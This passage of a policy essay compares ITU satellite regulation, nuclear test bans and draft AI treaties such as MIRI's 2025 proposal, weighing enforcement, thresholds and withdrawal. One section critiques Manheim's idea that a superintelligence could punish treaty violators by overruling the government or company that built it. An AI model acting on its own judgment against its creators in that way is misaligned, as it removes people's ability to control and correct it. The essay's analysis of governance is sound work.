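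Deletion is hard to reverse. Britain had until December 17, 2025 to replace an Inmarsat satellite that failed in 2023. It missed the deadline, and the Bureau removed the entry in January. According to ITU minutes, by the time the Board considered Britain's extension request in March, the Bureau had examined many other countries' filings as if the network were gone, and restoring the entry would have meant redoing that work. The Board can also impose a partial loss. Peter B. de Selding of Space Intel Report wrote in November 2026 that Open Cosmos, the British company that had missed its milestones, got its extension but lost half its planned constellation.

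These penalties work on operators that want protection for their signals, but they do little against governments that interfere deliberately or find the rules too burdensome. Italian FM stations have disturbed broadcasts in neighboring countries for years, and in July the Board could only express deep disappointment and again urge Italy to stop. Lithuania reported continuing interference with satellite navigation near the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, and Russia did not reply.

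### Starlink in Iran

SpaceX's Starlink service connects customers to the internet through small portable dishes, which transmit as well as receive. Iran prohibits them, citing security, but Iranians smuggle them in to get around censorship and internet shutdowns. The dishes therefore lack the government license that the Radio Regulations require. Iran's complaint first came before the Board in March 2023. It was mainly against Norway, which had filed the network with the ITU, and also against the United States.

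The two governments answered that Iran had given no evidence of particular dishes in use. Norway added that SpaceX couldn't practicably check whether each of its dishes worldwide was in a country that hadn't authorized the service. The Board rejected both arguments, according to the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*. It accepted that SpaceX had no general duty to track its customers' dishes. But it found that restrictions in customers' contracts were not enough, and that once Iran had reported unauthorized transmissions, Norway and SpaceX had to do what they practicably could to stop them, even if Iran couldn't say where the dishes were.

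SpaceX was evidently able to comply. In November 2025 the Board noted that the company had recently located and disabled more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally in another area. De Selding reported in January 2026 that Uganda got illegal terminals switched off within 24 hours.

Norway's better argument was based on the text of the relevant resolution, which directs governments to cooperate as far as they can in ending unauthorized transmissions but doesn't explicitly require an operator to locate dishes and turn them off. The Board called this an "implied requirement". Norway replied that the Board had no mandate to interpret the intentions of the conference that wrote the resolution, and said it would not force its operator to act without an explicit rule.

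In March 2026 the Board found that Norway was violating the regulations, but that the Board had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies as a penalty. The United States said the Board was exceeding its mandate. In July Iran asked again for a suspension. Neither Norway nor the United States had responded to Iran's latest complaint, and the Board repeated its ruling and its request to switch off the dishes. The Board will report the problem to the next conference on the Radio Regulations, in 2027. Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador on October 4, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026).

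The ITU's usual incentives fail in Iran's dispute over Starlink because they depend on operators wanting to avoid interference. An unlicensed dish in Tehran doesn't interfere with Starlink's signal, so SpaceX loses nothing by breaking the rule. Iran wants SpaceX to restrain itself, but the ITU regime was designed for coordination. Norway and the United States may also be reluctant to help Iran censor its citizens.

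The Board can delete a network that nobody uses, but it can't suspend one whose operator breaks a licensing rule. The 2027 conference could give it that power. SpaceX would then risk losing protection in every country it serves, which might matter more to the company than its customers in Iran. But the satellites would keep working, and the conference would have to adopt the change over American objections. An AI agreement that acts on companies through their governments would face the same difficulty if a government sided with its company. Its drafters would need to specify what the government or the company loses for a breach, and who decides.

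### Leaving a treaty, or half leaving it

A state may withdraw from the CTBT on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The 1963 treaty has a similar clause with three months' notice. In both, the state judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough. Such clauses make it easier for governments to join, and the notice period gives the other parties time to object or prepare.

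An AI agreement with the same six months' notice would give less protection. A government could assemble chips and data while staying within the limit, then start a 90-day training run the day its notice expired. The other parties would have about nine months from the announcement of its withdrawal until the model was finished. They could prepare their own runs in that time, but a state that had planned its exit would have a head start.

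Governments can also weaken a treaty without leaving it. On November 2, 2023, President Putin signed a law revoking Russia's 2000 ratification of the test ban treaty, so that Russia would have the same status as the United States. This was not a withdrawal, since a state can't withdraw from a treaty that isn't in force. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations in the network and said it would not test unless the United States did. International law still obliges a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose until the signatory makes clear that it won't become a party. The revocation therefore changed little in practice, apart from adding one more state that must ratify before the treaty can take effect.

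That February, Russia had also suspended its participation in New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States later revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could now inspect the other's weapons.

### The order to test "on an equal basis"

On October 29, 2025, President Trump announced on social media that, because of other countries' testing programs, he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". It was unclear what he meant. The podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the military, is responsible for explosive nuclear tests. The military tests missiles and other delivery systems, and Russia had just announced tests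 of a nuclear-powered missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then spoke of "resuming testing", which suggested explosions, but on November 2 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would cover the other parts of a weapon, without a nuclear explosion.

Putin responded that November by asking officials for proposals on preparing for possible tests. By December 2026 neither country had announced a nuclear explosion. The September blast in Nevada was the chemical experiment on detecting muffled tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects it with the accusation against China. In October the administration was pushing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site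 visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, said that month that no state was openly violating the test ban, but that the moratorium faced "unprecedented new challenges".

"Equal basis" describes the rule that sustains the moratorium, which is that each side does what the others do. Following the rule requires knowing what the others have done. The United States alleges a test at Lop Nur, but the evidence is inconclusive. If the United States matched that alleged test, it might be the first to break the moratorium while believing that another country already had.

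The model of repeated restraint leaves out the danger of false accusations. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, and that it responds by testing forever. Even if neither side ever cheats, the chance that restraint lasts 30 years is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. A shorter retaliation, after which both sides stop testing again, would help the agreement survive mistakes but would deter real cheating less.

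### What could punish a breach of an AI agreement

Cutting off the supply of chips is the most obvious penalty, since so few companies make them, but a violator would keep the chips it already had. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a violator whose computing capacity stood still for a year would end up with 38 percent of what it would otherwise have had. The penalty would do little to a government that could finish a decisive training run in 90 days, though it would hurt one that needed years to benefit from cheating.

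A chip embargo would also be weakest against the states that matter most, China and the United States. China makes some of its own chips, and in 2025 it answered American trade restrictions by limiting exports of rare earths, which many electronics manufacturers need. The United States depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, but both rely on American military protection and would hesitate to cut off supplies. An embargo would therefore work mainly against countries that import their chips and have little to retaliate with.

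Members that broke the rules could also lose shared benefits. If the leading developers provided other countries with models over the internet, they could cut off a violator within minutes, but they couldn't take back weights or research it had already copied. North Korea gave up the benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, and it tested a bomb three years later. The threat of losing access is strongest for a country that can't train comparable models itself, since a government about to produce something better than the shared models would lose almost nothing.

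The moratorium on nuclear testing is backed by the threat that if one state tests, others will too. A limit on AI training could be backed the same way, without a court or a vote. If one state exceeded the limit, the others would too, though they might be too late if the violator already had a decisive lead. If the limit existed because developers might lose control of a very capable system, each additional training run would add to the danger, including for the states that responded, so a violator might doubt that they would carry out the threat. False alarms would also do more harm than in nuclear testing, because a mistaken response would create another model that could be dangerous.

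Negotiators could make a collective penalty more credible by having it start automatically. The 2015 Iran deal did this with a "snapback" clause. Once a participant formally complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could block continued relief but could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China refused to recognize them. An AI agreement could similarly stop chip shipments to an accused state until the members voted to resume them. Because a deadlock would leave the shipments stopped, the agreement would also need a high standard of evidence to discourage false complaints.

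### Leaving the punishment to the AI

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could itself punish those who broke an agreement to build it. A state or company that secretly built one might gain so much that no government could punish it afterwards. Manheim therefore suggests that governments and companies publicly agree in advance that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed AI agreement should lose more than they gain by it. A future superintelligence that shared ordinary human values would learn of this from its training data or later, and could then punish the people who had cheated to create it or refuse to reward them. Anyone thinking of cheating would have to worry about this, even if no government could detect the project.

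The idea addresses the hardest case in the model of repeated restraint, where one party cheats and gets so far ahead that its rivals can no longer retaliate. It is also cheap because it needs no inspectors, and it could reinforce any other agreement.

A penalty of "more than they gain" is too small to deter cheating unless punishment is almost certain. If the penalty is m times the gain and the AI has a probability q of imposing it, the violator comes out ahead on average whenever q is less than 1/m. A penalty 10 percent larger than the gain therefore deters cheating only if the violator thinks the AI is at least 91 percent likely to impose it. If the penalty is three times the gain, a likelihood of about 33 percent is enough.

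There are reasons to think q would be low. Manheim concedes that an AI might obey its creators and ignore earlier agreements, but argues that building such an AI would be self-defeating because nobody could trust it. A government racing its rivals might well disagree, since it would want an AI that obeys it and no one else. It could also train the system to regard the agreement as unjust. An AI indifferent to human wishes might harm its creators, but not because they had broken a treaty.

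The proposal also requires an AI strong enough to overrule the government or company that built it, which is what many supporters of limits want to prevent. The AI would have to decide who had violated what, a question that took American and Soviet scientists more than a decade to settle for nuclear explosions above 150 kilotons. Manheim says the agreement would not be enough to ensure safety and hopes only that it would shift incentives at the margin. It might do that for leaders who already expect AI to develop a sense of fairness, but it would not restrain the others.

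### How each regime changes its rules

Governments revise the Radio Regulations at a world conference every three to four years. The next is in 2027, and roughly 80 percent of its agenda concerns satellites and other systems above the ground, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ITU Secretary-General* (2026). Each conference drafts the agenda for the next one, which gives engineers several years to study the proposals. A separate conference every four years elects the Board and can amend the ITU's constitution, according to the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU, 2026). Governments scheduled the 2026 conference for Doha in November, but kept Geneva in reserve for January 2027 because of the conflict in the Middle East, according to RCC's *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026).

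The CTBT's text has not changed since 1996. Its amendment procedures apply only after it enters into force, and even then a single vote against an amendment would defeat it. The 1963 treaty is nearly as rigid, because each of its three founders can veto changes. When other members tried in 1991 to extend it to underground tests, the United States and Britain blocked the change.

| Rule | Who can change it | Does each state have to approve? |
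|---|---|---|
| The CTBT's ban | A majority of members, if none votes against | Yes, all who voted for the change must ratify it |
| Technical details of CTBT monitoring | The Executive Council, unless a member objects within 90 days | No, and after an objection the members' conference decides |
| Radio Regulations | A world conference | Yes, but three years' silence counts as consent |
| Timetables for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals | Two-thirds of members, if they can't reach consensus | No |

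The CTBT suffers less than one might expect from having a fixed text, because its limit of zero cannot go out of date and a nuclear explosion is physically the same event as in 1996. The ITU has to revise its rules because people keep inventing new uses for radio. Its cycle of three to four years has mostly been fast enough for satellites that take years to build, but it has been slow for Starlink. If the 2027 conference settles the Iranian case, it will do so more than four years after the complaint first reached the Board.

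AI changes much faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles, while the most advanced models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. One benchmark doesn't measure everything a model can do, but a negotiator who had assumed AI couldn't solve such puzzles would have been wrong within eight months. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls 64-fold between one four-year conference and the next, and a treaty with a fixed compute ceiling would be badly out of date before its first review.

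### Letting a technical body change the limits

The last row of the table comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Its members can tighten the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers without asking parliaments to ratify the change, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment. An AI treaty could similarly require a ceiling on training runs and let a body of experts or a vote of the members adjust the number.

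Procedures for revising international rules work only as quickly as governments agree to use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its lists of chemicals to change without a full amendment. The first such change added the Novichok nerve agents and took effect in June 2020, more than two years after attackers used one in the English town of Salisbury. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which exporting countries agree on lists of sensitive technology, requires consensus for every update, and Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of single-handedly blocking updates.

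A common objection is that states will not let outsiders decide how far they may develop a strategic technology. The Radio Regulations Board provides some evidence for and against this. In July 2026 it adopted several new rules of procedure, which fill in details of the treaty, after sending drafts to all members. Only the United States had commented, and the Board changed one text as a result. Governments evidently accept this much delegation. But when the Board's interpretation of a resolution would have required Starlink to turn off customers' dishes, the United States disputed the Board's right to decide. The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging case, but industry found substitutes for most of the chemicals it restricted, and there may be no substitute for the largest AI models.

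States might delegate more readily if they knew how much power they were giving up. Suppose a treaty set a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP and let a technical body lower it once a year to match progress in algorithms. Estimates of how long that progress takes to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance range from 5 to 14 months, so the treaty could require the first year's new ceiling to be between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Each government would then know the strictest possible first-year ceiling before it signed.

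The treaty would also have to say what happens if the body can't agree on a new ceiling. If the old ceiling stays in place, any member that benefits from a looser limit has a reason to cause a deadlock. If the ceiling falls automatically, that member has to persuade the others to stop it. But an automatic decline can't continue for long. A ceiling of 10^26 operations that halved every eight months would drop to about 5.5 × 10^23 in five years, less than twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Far more companies and universities could afford a run of that size, so inspectors would have to monitor many more developers than the handful they started with.

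## Draft AI agreements that borrow these designs

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods, published a draft treaty to stop anyone from doing so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites historical precedents for each part of the treaty, mostly from arms control. It uses them as evidence that governments can agree to such rules, and argues separately that the rules would work for AI. The draft is the most thorough attempt to apply the older designs to AI, so it also shows where they don't fit.

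### A council of two

Each party would promise not to build superintelligence or permit work that materially advances toward it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorized development above its limits is aimed at building superintelligence. The 1976 agreement on peaceful nuclear explosions similarly counted every explosion inside a declared test site as a weapon test.

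The drafters modeled this promise on Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers agreed not to help others get nuclear weapons. That treaty is a weak precedent for a rule that must never be broken. By the drafters' count, four countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty. The drafters consider one superintelligence built outside their agreement to be as dangerous as a large thermonuclear war.

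The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. They would at first be its only members, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. The drafters compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and can find a state in breach by majority vote. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council would also have to approve short-notice inspections by consensus, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own data centers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft takes these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for its weaker rule by stationing inspectors from both countries at data centers and leaving each country free to use its own spies and satellites.

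The drafters have a better precedent for including Taiwan, which couldn't easily sign a treaty alongside China. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Thresholds far below today's largest models

The times in the table are for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, calculating with 8-bit numbers at half the chips' peak speed.

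| Training computation | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

The largest estimated training run so far, for GPT-6 Astra, used about 940 times the ceiling. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling. Under the draft, owners could keep running those models but not retrain them on a large scale. The draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, to stop developers from lowering their totals by changing numerical precision.

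The drafters cite the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 as a precedent for a numerical cap. But that limit interfered little with the American weapons program, while a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would end frontier training. The drafters' other two examples are closer precedents. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Both treaties, however, left the parties with large fleets or arsenals.

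Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit all its code and training data, and it could use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector on site would then both have to approve the run in writing. None of the test bans lets a rival veto an activity in advance. Even in the ITU, a neighbor's refusal to agree doesn't necessarily keep a satellite out of the Register. Each government could use its veto to hold up the other's companies for reasons unrelated to safety, although the technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

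In an emergency, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A deadlock would therefore restore the old threshold, which would favor whichever government preferred a looser limit.

The thresholds would also miss most distillation. The further training in the *s1* experiment, for example, took about one-thousandth of the computation that would require approval.

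### Finding every cluster of more than 16 chips

A "covered chip cluster" is any connected group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two standard eight-chip servers are just within the limit. The threshold in the US export rule of November 2026 is about 47 times higher. Governments would have 120 days to move every covered cluster into declared facilities and register it, and would update the register every 90 days. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

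START required the two governments to exchange the locations of their long-range missiles, and it kept missiles away from space-launch sites so that inspectors could tell the two apart. The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to declare their production facilities, and they declared 97. These precedents support the idea of a declared list, but they cover silos and factories, not data centers. The drafters think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

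Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory. The precedent is the 1987 missile treaty, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a missile plant. The drafters admit that a chip's purpose is harder to recognize from outside than a missile's, though AI chips do have unusually large amounts of fast memory. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but selling chipmaking machines would require both governments' consent, because a state might join, build up its factories and then leave.

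Inside the data centers, inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeated computations. The IAEA already operates more than 1,400 cameras and has placed over 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. But a seal is used to show that nobody has opened a container, and AI chips have to keep running while inspectors monitor them. The draft therefore requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. This differs greatly from the test bans, under which China suffered no penalty when the evidence about Lop Nur was inconclusive. Under the draft, the same degree of doubt would shut down a data center.

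### Banning research as well as training

The drafters estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that would take 16 chips two years to train today would take them 27 days three years from now. An agreement that limited only computation would require monitoring smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

They therefore propose banning the research too. The ban would cover better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, but research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The drafters consider this feasible because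 the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, though some 70,000 people attend the leading conferences.

This part of the draft has the least support in treaty history. Its main precedent, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, was a domestic law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, but didn't stop weapons research. In 1975, biologists at a meeting in Asilomar, California, agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA, but their guidelines were voluntary. A center founded in 1994 paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work, which helped because many had lost their livelihoods. Leading AI researchers would be much more expensive to redirect. The CTBT bans nuclear explosions but lets weapons laboratories do other research.

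The plan to monitor researchers also assumes that people do the research. The drafters thought the models of the time were probably not capable enough to contribute much. They wrote that once models could automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive monitoring. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI development might soon involve few or no people.

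### States outside the agreement and the way in

Members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, so access to chips would be a reason to join. If a non-member still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its facilities with cyber or military force. MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for lawful military action. Under Chapter VII, the Security Council authorizes force, whereas the draft would let members act on credible evidence and have the Executive Council review the attack. Neither the test bans nor the ITU's rules contain anything similar.

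A member could leave on 12 months' notice, twice what the CTBT requires. During that year it would have to help the other members remove its ability to pursue superintelligence, and it is hard to see who could make the United States or China do that.

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. The two powers would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up direct lines between officials and notify each other of major training runs, which is about as far as Daley's declaration regime goes. Next they would negotiate limits and test verification together, and other countries would join after that.

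Work is already under way on one part of the second stage, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps toward it. The drafters would like AI agreements to advance in stages, as the test bans did, but it took 33 years to get from the first test ban treaty to the comprehensive one.

### An earlier cap and a conditional treaty

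Two years before the MIRI draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a 10^24 FLOP run in 2025 could match one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, so the same ceiling allows more capable models in the later draft. The MIRI draft is also looser on existing models. Miotti would have prohibited people from possessing or using any model above the ceiling, which would be impossible to enforce for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

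Miotti's treaty would require governments to report their own large concentrations of chips and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. Governments would commit only to negotiate the inspection agency later "in good faith", the same open-ended promise the nuclear powers made about disarmament. The MIRI draft improves on this by specifying the inspectors' powers from the start.

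In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP and suggested a conditional treaty, in which crossing the threshold leads to an audit instead of a ban. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and examine each model above it at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause.

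This resembles the ITU's procedure more than a test ban, because a satellite that exceeds the ITU's interference threshold also faces negotiations instead of a ban. A conditional treaty would restrict developers much less than the MIRI draft, because any model that passed could go ahead, whatever its size.

But the conditional treaty depends on judgments that the institutes can't yet make reliably. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its tests can't certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of some dangerous skill probably lacks the skill, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers questions about biology correctly may be unable to help an amateur build a weapon.

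The proposal also leaves open what happens when the evidence is unclear. One sentence says the institutes must be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while the next says a pause follows if they determine that it does. An inconclusive test would stop development under the first rule but not the second. Such results may be common because the tests are still immature.

The most intrusive tests require security clearances, so an institute may be able to perform them only on models from its own country. The United States and China would then each have to trust the other's institute to judge the other's models. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, though five Chinese organizations together did similar work. The researchers suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but governments would remain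 responsible for enforcing a pause. The MIRI draft requires approval from both sides for the same reason.

### Hidden work, lost benefits and disagreement about the danger

Critics of a treaty can point out that secret AI work is harder to detect than a nuclear test, and the MIRI draft's own figures support them. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and the drafters aren't sure anyone could find a site of that size.

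The drafters reply that intelligence agencies, sales records, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers would together make a hidden project risky. They insist on locating existing chips as well as new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Their low ceiling adds a margin of safety, since a cheat with the same 1,000 chips could exceed it quickly but would need about 30 years to match the largest known training run.

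That margin holds only if algorithms don't improve. If they became three times as efficient each year for three more years, the hidden site could match today's largest run in about 13 months. The draft's answer to the detection problem therefore depends on its research ban, the part that inspectors would find hardest to verify.

Another objection is that far more businesses use AI than needed nuclear explosions. The drafters concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful capabilities, give up the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialized ones, and that even a 10 percent risk of extinction would be worse than these losses. The exemption for existing models is valuable, and an agreement signed now would preserve much more capable models than one signed in 2025 would have. But if those models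 can do AI research, the drafters' reasoning would require restricting their use, so waiting may preserve less than it seems to.

The exemption also worries people who want stricter limits. As long as chips exist, a state could break out of the agreement quickly, whereas without them the world would have perhaps a decade of warning. The drafters kept the chips because they expect monitoring to work and think a harsher treaty would be even harder to get states to accept.

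Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the risk, but add that governments unconvinced of the extinction risk might want a halt for other reasons, such as unemployment, terrorism or the military balance.

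Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is a difficult case for this reply. He has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, as high as the figure the drafters consider sufficient, yet he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes careful developers can make the risk very small. Evidently, people can agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about whether a treaty would reduce it.

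The draft could also help a repressive government, because it centralizes chips and tracks researchers. The draft's answer is that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. That answer is strong if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it, but weaker for someone who doubts either, because the monitoring would begin at once.

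### What governments and companies had proposed by December 2026

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These commitments are voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving them legal force. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

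Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors. These audits are the accord's nearest equivalent to an inspection, but an auditor hired by a company is less independent than an IAEA inspector, and no foreign government takes part. The accord does not cap training, require a waiting period or set penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves", which is fair as long as the accord remains voluntary.

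Amodei's November plan is a proposal for American law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. The government could block risky training. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The ITU's procedure also has waiting periods, which are useful because they give other governments time to object to a planned satellite. The wait in Amodei's plan could also be useful if evaluators tested the new model during it and the government could act on their findings. But foreign governments would have no part in it. The plan's international side consists of safety talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls.

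Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan on its own. It postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company's restraint achieves little while its competitors continue, which is the usual argument for a treaty.

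In September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his legislative proposals then met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

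Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact is the only one of the three meant as an agreement among governments. Britain wants to conclude it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact aims to ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts check developers' work, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will propose international standards for discussion.

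The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the Compact could reach nearly all frontier developers through their governments. Setting common standards and reporting incidents are mostly coordination problems, which states have solved more easily than problems that require restraint. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations aren't binding. The principle that people must keep control of AI would restrict developers only if governments agreed on what it prohibits, which the Compact doesn't yet specify.

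None of the three 2026 initiatives caps training or lets one government inspect another's data centers. They also do not ration computing power, as tradable permits would, or offer countries a share in a joint project modeled on Intelsat.

| Proposal | Limit on training | Declaration | Outside checks | Waiting period | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's cap, 2023 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Governments report large groups of chips | Left to later negotiations | None | Reports to the UN Security Council |
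| Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Pause if the risk is unacceptable | Cloud companies report customers' use of computing power | Safety institutes and accredited auditors | No fixed period | Each government enforces the pause |
| MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Clusters of more than 16 chips, and runs above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site | Until inspectors approve a run; 12 months to withdraw | Sanctions, then cyber or military action |
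| White House accord, September 2026 | None | None to other governments | Auditors hired by the companies | None | None |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Government may block risky training | Risk assessments | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Would depend on the law |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | None | Risks and incidents | Independent experts | None | None so far |
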